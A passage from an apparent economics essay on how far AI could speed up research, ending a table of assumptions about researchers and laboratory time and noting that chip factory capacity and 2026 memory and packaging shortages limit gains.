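| Researchers and laboratories matter equally, and each can partly replace the other | 3.2× | 340× |
| Every researcher needs a fixed amount of laboratory time | 1× | 14× |

The middle row uses the square root of ten because it assumes that effort rises with the square root of each input. The 33,000-fold figure is far beyond what the process limits described earlier would allow, so the first row is best treated as a reason to doubt the formula. Bloom's data don't show which row is most accurate because they combine spending on people and equipment into a single sum.

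Even successful research adds little computing until factories can put its results into production. A better processor design would not ease the 2026 shortages of memory and packaging, although AI could help with them if it found ways to get more working chips out of existing factories.
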